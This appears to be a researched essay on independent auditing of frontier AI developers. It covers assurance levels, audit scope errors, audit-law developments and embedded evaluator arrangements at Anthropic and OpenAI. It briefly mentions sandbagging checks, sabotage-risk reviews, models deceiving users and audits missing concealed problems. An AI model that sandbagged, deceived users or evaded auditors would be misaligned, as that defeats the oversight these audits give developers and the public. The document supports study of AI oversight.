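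### What outsiders can add

The main argument for audits is that the public can't check a developer's most important claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside experts secure access to confidential information so they can verify these claims and compare the company's systems and practices with relevant standards. They argue that more openness would not be enough, because some details would help thieves or attackers if published and others would mean little to non-experts. An auditor can read the full safety case, question the staff who ran the tests and publish a conclusion without revealing confidential details.

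Audits also check companies' self-reporting. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting a company certify too much of its own work under commercial pressure. In AI, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report drew on misconduct that Anthropic's own assessment had missed.

A public result can also influence the company. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that published audits and certificates give companies a reason to improve, since customers and investors can see the results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who once led responsible-AI strategy at Meta, is more cautious, saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (*CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). If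 an auditor finds a fault and nobody has to fix it, the system is no safer than before.

Few audits of frontier AI come close to the proposal. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators could only query a model as ordinary users do. System cards sometimes left out the evaluators' methods or even their names. Evaluators mostly examined models, and seldom how a company makes decisions about safety. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more auditing. Their proposals therefore deserve scrutiny, but readers can easily confirm the limits on access from the system cards.

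### Four assurance levels

An assurance level is a stated grade of how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Financial auditors already distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for audits of frontier developers. Each level gives auditors the access included in the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
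|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; its chain of thought; some internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff | Possible now, with early pilots complete |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use; safety cases and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red teaming, checks for sandbagging, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
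| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as the company makes them | Uncertain, perhaps early 2027 with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; inspections of buildings at short notice | Checks on the hardware, several independent audit teams, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, perhaps late 2027 with prompt investment |

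A good result at AAL-1 supports only a limited claim. In the paper's example, auditors who queried a system for three weeks report that they found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The time limit and type of access are part of the finding, because another team might reveal the ability with more time or by training the model further. A developer that shortens the finding to "auditors found that our model can't help with cyberattacks" is wrongly treating the auditors' failure to find the ability as proof that the model lacks it.

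At this level, auditors can find dangerous capabilities that appear under standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and obvious conflicts between a company's policies and its documents. They largely take the company's word for the rest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some industries wouldn't call such a short engagement an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

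At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They could report, for example, that they had reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure for a particular model. They can also catch careless safety work and cherry-picked results. But they examine only samples, and assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

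Neither level is therefore likely to catch deception. Suppose an audit would detect 60% of serious honest mistakes but only 5% of serious problems that the developer is hiding, and would never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, a reviewer who saw a 30% chance of an honest mistake should lower it to about 15%, but a 10% chance of a hidden problem would fall only to about 9.5%. These percentages are invented, since Brundage and colleagues attach no detection rates to their levels, but they show why a reviewer should ask about mistakes and deception separately.

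AAL-3 auditors could expose most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. But when the stakes are very high, someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity still wouldn't rely on them. AAL-4 is meant for that situation, such as checking whether the United States and China are both keeping to an AI safety agreement.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, and the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

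One drawback of the scheme is that a single number describes both how much of a company the auditors examined and how sure they are of their findings. Auditors can examine very little and still be very sure of a narrow claim. For example, repeating 50 of the invoice agent's access requests would take little time and no access to the developer's boardroom, yet it could strongly support the claim that the engineers reported the access test correctly. A reviewer therefore learns more from the level and the exact claim together than from the level alone.

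### Correct about the part, wrong about the whole

An abstraction error occurs when someone draws a conclusion about a whole system or company from a correct finding about one part of it. The auditor may have made no mistakes, and the error may come only when a customer or journalist misreads her report. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen.

An audit may cover only a company's best-behaved system. AI companies run many systems, including research models, special versions for large customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might find a public chatbot well controlled while an internal coding agent, built on a stronger model, can change the company's software with little supervision. If a company runs ten systems and one is dangerous, an auditor who examines one at random has a 10% chance of choosing it, but the chance may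 be close to zero if the company chooses.

**Changes in configuration.** A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, filters, tools and memory. After an audit, a developer might let its chatbot browse the web, loosen a filter that had blocked too many harmless requests, or send some users to a cheaper model at busy times. The audited model would be the same, but the audit would no longer describe what the affected users get. Cisco's results for Grok with reasoning on and off show how much one setting can matter.

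A system can be unsafe even if an audit finds that each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a dangerous request but answer harmless-looking questions in separate chats, and someone can combine the answers. Two agents that are each safe alone can also be unsafe together. Suppose an invoice agent can mark invoices as ready but can't pay them, and a second agent pays whatever the first has marked. An auditor who tests each agent alone may find that both follow their instructions. But a fraudster who deceives the invoice agent with a false invoice can get money out of the company without any employee seeing the payment. Judging a system by one part can also make it look too dangerous. A model with alarming abilities may pose little risk if the controls around it are strong.

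A developer may check every customer's identity, limit the number of requests and watch for abuse, yet keep the model's weights on a poorly protected internal server. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. An auditor who examined only the public product would miss this more serious weakness. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies.

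The paper concludes that auditors should examine the whole company, including its models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making. Records of computing use, for example, can reveal a model that nobody told the auditors about. An AAL-1 audit rules out few of these errors. An AAL-2 audit rules out some changes in configuration, because the auditors check that the model they tested is the one in use.

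A company-wide audit matters most when the claim is about the company. A narrow audit may be enough for a narrow claim if the report lists the assumptions the auditor had to make. A report on the invoice agent could state that the finding covers one version with one set of tools, and excludes any other software that acts on the agent's output. Anyone who connected the two agents could then see the payment problem.

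### When a finding should lapse

Even a well-defined finding goes out of date, and the certificate on the developer's website looks the same when it does. If there is a 5% chance each week that the developer makes a change big enough to alter an audit's result, the finding has about a 54% chance of still describing the product after 12 weeks.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to name the conditions on which it rests, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of them changes, the finding should automatically lose its status until someone has reviewed it. For the invoice agent, the conditions might be:

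- the developer has not replaced or retrained the model;
- the agent has no new tools or permissions;
- the company has not changed the agent's instructions;
- no other system acts on the agent's output without human approval.

A fixed expiry date is simpler, but it works badly if some of what was assessed changes much faster than the rest. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs, releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the system's everyday behaviour continuously. Similarly, an aviation organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

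AI researchers have not agreed on how much a model's abilities must change before an audit lapses, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for when an error is large enough to count. Auditors would never finish if every small update voided their findings, but if only a new model name did, a developer could change almost everything else and keep the audit. One workable compromise is to repeat a short set of the original tests after each update and order a full review if the results shift.

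### How an audit can meet a standard and miss its purpose

A standard that tells auditors what they have to do can still fail to make audits more reliable. The best evidence of this comes from forensic science. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studies audits of software that American crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. The software compares a sample from a crime scene with a suspect's DNA and reports a likelihood ratio, which a prosecutor may present in court. Before using the software in real cases, a laboratory has to test it on samples from known contributors. Jin and colleagues treat these tests as audits, although the laboratory is checking a tool it wants to use.

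A standard called ASB 018, published in 2020, sets requirements for such tests. Its main purpose is to establish the kinds of sample for which a laboratory has shown the software to be reliable. In two federal cases, courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. Judges may also take compliance with the standard as a sign of quality, and one court counted it in favour of admitting the evidence.

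Jin and colleagues found five audit reports in a public repository, from laboratories in New York City, Colorado, Florida and Maryland. All concerned versions of STRmix, one of the two leading programs. The analysis had four steps:

1. The lead researcher extracted every action that the standard says a laboratory "shall" take, chose the most permissive reading wherever the wording was unclear, and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it.
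2. She coded the standard and its factsheet, meaning that she labelled and grouped passages, to work out what the standard's authors wanted at five stages, from choosing the scope to publishing the results.
3. She coded the reports in the same way, to see what the laboratories had done at each stage.
4. She returned to the standard to find the wording that allowed the differences.

All five reports could pass as compliant with the standard, but they fell short of its aims. The first problem was their scope. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong number can distort the result. In their main tests, two laboratories gave the software the true number, which an analyst in a real case wouldn't know. One of the New York audits used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of the 40 samples with five contributors.

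The laboratories also avoided judging their results. In Maryland's tests, the software wrongly included up to 1.3% of non-contributors (false positives) and wrongly excluded up to 16% of true contributors. The report concluded that the software had performed "as expected" but had never stated what error rates would be acceptable. One New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". None of the five used the errors to identify the kinds of sample that the laboratory should not analyse, although that was the main purpose of the exercise.

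The standard's wording made this possible:

| Wording or omission in ASB 018 | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| Laboratories shall "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors. | A laboratory could comply without measuring how analysts' mistakes affect accuracy. |
| The definition of the system covers software and hardware but leaves out the analyst. | A laboratory could test the program without the person who operates it. |
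| Laboratories shall perform "sufficient" studies, with no minimum or criterion. | One audit tested the consistency of repeated runs on a single four-person sample, another on eight samples. |
| The standard speaks of "limitations" without defining them or requiring a list. | A laboratory could observe errors and set no limits on use. |

This is strong evidence about what the standard permits, but weaker evidence about how people apply it. Only Maryland's report claimed to comply. Three of the others predate the standard, and the fourth doesn't mention it. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly than Jin and colleagues did. STRmix's makers say that 91 American laboratories use it, so five voluntary reports may not be typical. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving DNA evidence, which gives them relevant knowledge but also a professional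 stake in the subject.

Still, if inadequate audits can comply this easily, compliance can't be strong evidence that an audit is adequate. If the five audits were a random sample of inadequate audits, we could be 95% confident that at least 55% of inadequate audits can pass on a permissive reading. An adequate audit would then be at most about 1.8 times as likely to pass as an inadequate one.

Audits under New York City's Local Law 144 have a different weakness, because companies decide whether they need one. The law requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly audit for racial and sex bias and publish a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The law sets no pass mark, so a completed audit can have a bad result.

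In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported in *Null Compliance* that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the legal definition. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, so a missing report is hard to interpret. The published reports may also show better results than the average tool would get, since an employer with a bad result has more reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

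Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and traced many of its problems to vague definitions, including who counts as an independent auditor. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

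Standards for AI audits could avoid some of these faults. Jin and colleagues recommend that standard writers state a standard's goals in detail, name who must do what, set minimum activities and require the intermediate steps. For the invoice agent, a requirement to "address the risk of unauthorised disclosure" would repeat the mistakes of ASB 018. A better requirement would make the developer state the highest acceptable breach rate before testing, run enough tempting cases to detect a higher rate, and list the tasks for which it had not shown the agent to be safe.

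### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. Advocates had wanted the same requirement in California's and New York's frontier AI laws, but neither final law included it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. It requires audits of large frontier developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

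Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed law, an outside auditor examines each year whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties. These include publishing and following a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and reporting on new models. The auditor has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents. In her report, she has to assess the developer's internal controls, describe any material deviations, and explain her methods and the information she reviewed. The bill also contains rules on payment, financial interests and publication.

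Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work as intended. The bill's text only partly supports this, because each developer writes its own framework. The framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" matters such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Like "address" in the DNA standard, that word sets no minimum, so a developer could set a lax threshold, follow it faithfully and get a favourable report.

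The bill tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria for frontier AI detailed enough to use. Auditors may therefore have to decide for themselves what much of the law means before 2028.

The audits could be more useful because the same part of the bill forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who checks compliance with that rule has grounds to compare the company's public claims with its internal test results. Her report could provide backing evidence for claims about particular models if she makes that comparison, but it will provide indirect assurance if she checks only that the required documents exist. Her account of her methods should show readers which she did, unless the developer has redacted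 it.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. For a company above the revenue threshold, even a $3 million penalty is less than 1% of annual revenue.

California regulates AI auditors but does not require audits. Two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 create a register, compulsory from 2029, for people who audit AI systems for compliance with state law, and a voluntary government credential for organisations that meet higher standards. Newsom has ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit may help a company reduce its legal liability for harm, which gives developers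 a reason to buy one. Registration shows only that an auditor is allowed to do the work, so a reviewer still has to read the audit's findings.

Tam's *United States*, an overview of frontier AI rules, reports that Congress had several proposals for compulsory outside review but that none had become law by November 2026. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which would place outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that registered evaluators would regularly review each large developer and its models, and would have 72 hours to report certain imminent dangers to the Department of Commerce. The evaluators would have to examine the models themselves, which goes further than a yearly compliance check. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation,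 so it could displace the Illinois audits, possibly before the first one takes place.

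## How payment, selection and control of publication affect an audit

A technically sound audit can still mislead the public, because the company being audited usually influences who does the audit and what happens to the results. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent wants an audit to show customers. At every stage from the contract to the published report, the developer can make a favourable result more likely without asking anyone to lie.

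### From contract to public report

The developer first chooses an auditor. It can talk to several firms and hire the one with the least demanding methods, or accept an organisation but reject some of its staff. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agreed to send staff into OpenAI for six weeks from early December 2026. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must approve these people and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but an outsider can't tell whether a candidate was rejected on one of them or for being a harsh critic.

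The contract then sets the audit's scope and length. A developer that doubts its agent's behaviour can restrict the audit to the access controls, or leave too little time for difficult tests. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and got four days. Under AEF-1, a disclosure standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

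An auditor who depends on the developer for next year's income has a reason to avoid offending it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes less obvious ties, such as owning shares in the developer or hoping for a job there. Refusing payment removes only some of these pressures. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but that companies have given it access and tokens (credit for using their models). METR has disclosed that such benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies.

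Once the audit starts, the developer can refuse to provide documents or interviews. It usually also reads the draft report. It should be able to correct a wrong version number or remove instructions that would help an attacker. A columnist in Financial Express argued that correcting facts isn't editorial control, but that a dispute over wording shouldn't stop a finding from being published.

Audits differ in who decides what to publish. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that it reported outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge their relevance. METR wrote the public text of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* after the participating companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

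### When a favourable report says little

Suppose an audit has the same pass rates as the illustrative test, 95% for safe systems and 20% for unsafe ones, so a pass has the same likelihood ratio of 4.75. If the developer commissions exactly one audit and publishes a pass, the ratio is still 4.75 even if the developer would have hidden a bad result, because an unsafe system had only a 20% chance of passing. But the public would get no warning from a hidden bad result, since it looks the same as no audit.

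The ratio falls when the developer gets more than one chance. It might respond to a bad result by hiring another auditor, then publish the first favourable report and never mention the others. If the developer is willing to try up to *k* auditors, and their results are independent once we know whether the system is safe, then:

**likelihood ratio = (1 − 0.05ᵏ) / (1 − 0.8ᵏ)**

| Auditors the developer is willing to try | Chance that an unsafe system gets a favourable report | Likelihood ratio | Probability of safety, from 50% |
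|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.75 | 83% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 53% |

Every auditor in this example is honest and equally skilled. Changing the scope and repeating the audit, or controlling the drafts, would have a similar effect. If the developer could get half of all unfavourable reports rewritten as favourable ones, 60% of unsafe systems would get a favourable one from a single audit, and the ratio would be about 1.6. If the developer could get all of them rewritten or replaced, the ratio would be 1 and the report would be worthless as evidence.

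A reviewer should ask how many audits the developer commissioned and what happened to each. Developers could make this easy to answer by publicly registering every audit before it starts. If everyone knew that an audit had taken place and that the developer publishes good results and hides bad ones, a missing report would be as strong a warning as a published bad result.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

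The best evidence that these arrangements change what auditors write comes from a field experiment on factories. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They kept 240 plants under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

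- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random selection of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, they paid auditors partly according to how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when 59% did. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit. If every violation they reported was real, they cleared 52 of every 59 offending plants, or 88%. A clean report then had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.1, and raised the probability that a plant complied only from 41% to 44%.

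The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. If the reduction was the same for particulate matter, auditors would have cleared only about 10 of every 59 offending plants, and a clean report would have raised the probability of compliance from 41% to about 80%. The same auditors made fewer false reports under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, mainly where it had been worst.

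Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so they can't show how much assigning auditors at random would achieve without central payment or back-checks. The back-checks may also be harder to copy for AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with the auditor's, but a second team looking for deception in a model may miss it for the same reason the first team did. The experiment is still strong evidence that auditors respond to who selects, pays and checks them, because plants were assigned to the treatment and control groups at random, which rules out most other explanations.

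### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged mortgages into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. Investors took the top grade, AAA, to mean that they would almost certainly get their money back. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could go to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by the US Congress, found in its 2011 report that 83% of the mortgage securities that the agency Moody's graded AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

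The agencies had poor incentives even though the government had officially recognised them. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that a strict agency would have lost business at once, while any penalty for lax ratings was years away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival. But payment was only part of the problem, because the Commission also blamed the agencies' models. A centrally paid analyst would have made the same mistake using a model that underestimated the danger of a nationwide fall in house prices.

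Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in a 2009 theoretical paper that published ratings can be too generous even if every agency gives its honest estimate, because an issuer can collect several ratings and publish the most favorable. The issuer gains more from this when securities are complicated, since honest analysts disagree more about them. The same should apply to frontier AI, where two competent auditors may reach different conclusions about one model. A developer could choose the more favorable audit and truthfully state that it had pressured neither auditor.

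### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. The Nimrod had a safety case meant to find this kind of danger, and Haddon-Cave judged that a competent one would have prevented the accident.

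The aerospace company BAE Systems wrote most of the Nimrod safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. The Ministry's Nimrod team managed the work, and the defence technology company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. When BAE presented its reports at a meeting in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell its customer at the meeting how large these gaps were.

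QinetiQ's staff could have discovered the gaps by reading the reports, but Haddon-Cave found that they had not done so. QinetiQ still supported signing off the work. Its approval had a likelihood ratio of 1, because QinetiQ would have given it whatever the reports contained. The Ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered inadequate.

The aircraft's past record made all this easier. Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, and Haddon-Cave described a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway", which turned the safety case into paperwork. But engineers had added a hot-air system in 1979 and permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in 1989, and both contributed to the fire risk, so earlier flights were poor evidence about the modified aircraft. In November 2004 a hot-air duct failed on another Nimrod, which landed safely,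 but this warning did not lead to a proper review of the danger.

Central payment would not have solved the Nimrod problem, because QinetiQ already worked for the Ministry and not for the company whose work it was meant to check. Someone also had to check whether QinetiQ had done its job. A short test would have been enough, such as asking QinetiQ to name the three worst hazards still open.

### Promises of independent evaluation at AI companies

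In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Amodei wanted evaluators to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and that OpenAI took much the same position days later.

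Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's products. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict of interest in either company's press release.

The negotiations over publication were harder than the companies' promises suggested. Two unnamed people told Reuters that until at least 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its work with evaluators, and that the evaluators it already knew decided their own methods and findings. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, and told Reuters that it usually removes secret details and that evaluators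 can disclose when the cuts are large.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator. METR is alone in the top tier and can publish without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

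A favourable report from the lowest tier therefore deserves less weight than the same report from the top tier, unless readers can learn in some other way that Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one to be published. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is limited because a bank can't choose its examiner or end the arrangement.

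The first large test of these freedoms came on 5 November, when METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work had started earlier and was separate from the embedded scheme. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

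METR was able to publish disagreements with Anthropic in a month when the company was planning to sell shares to the public. METR's agreement that the risk is low therefore carries more weight than the same statement from an evaluator that has never published anything unwelcome. But this wasn't a severe test of Anthropic's tolerance of disagreement, since some investors may like to hear that the company is speeding up.

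Readers still can't check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help rivals speed up too, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

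### The Hugging Face review and the dismissals

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two people from METR and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt examine its records. METR took no payment. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. The reviewers had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

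The reviewers disclosed these weaknesses themselves, which makes their report easier to weigh. It is good evidence of the misconduct they documented, but much weaker evidence that nothing else happened. Charging no fee protected them from the pressure that payment can create, but their time was still limited.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside reviewers. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reasons for the dismissals.

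In statements collected in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the researchers added that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, as reported in The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*.

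OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and declined to discuss individual cases. Financial Express reproduced their statement in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

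Outsiders can't settle the dispute from these statements. OpenAI may have a duty to keep personnel matters private, and the researchers may not know everything the investigation found. OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise on embedded auditors. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The terms OpenAI later offered its auditors are better evidence of whether it meant what it said.

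The dismissals could weaken future audits whichever account is true. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure what they may safely tell an auditor. If tests alone would reveal 60% of serious faults, and candid employees would reveal half of the rest, the auditor would miss 20%. If employees stopped talking, she would miss 40%. Assuming she never raised a false alarm, the likelihood ratio for a clean report would then fall from 5 to 2.5, halving its weight as evidence. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

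### OpenAI's terms for its assessors

OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI company Goodfire. Readers can compare the assessors' published terms with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Assessment | People, time and access | What the developer controls | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Withholds customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Its own assessments without approval, and its opinion of any redactions |
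| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with access limited to agreed areas | Selects which employees they can interview, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Two reports after redactions, with an account of how these limit the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | Approves the staff and decides on requests for more access | A report on released models only, with a list of the requests that OpenAI refused |

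METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Zvi considers this closer to contract work than to an audit.

Critics argue that Altman has not kept his promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow access and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can reveal an auditor's blind spots. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Korbak, who called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones is also critical, although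 its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Transluce, which accepted the terms, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no common standards yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Under the terms Zvi quotes, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what employees have said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. That right lets readers see where selection may have occurred, though it doesn't prevent it.

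The restriction on Transluce is the most serious for outside readers. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, the public report will contain no more about that model than if Transluce had found nothing wrong. The absence of bad findings about internal models in the public report therefore can't support a safety case. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so the audit may still lead OpenAI to fix the problem. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

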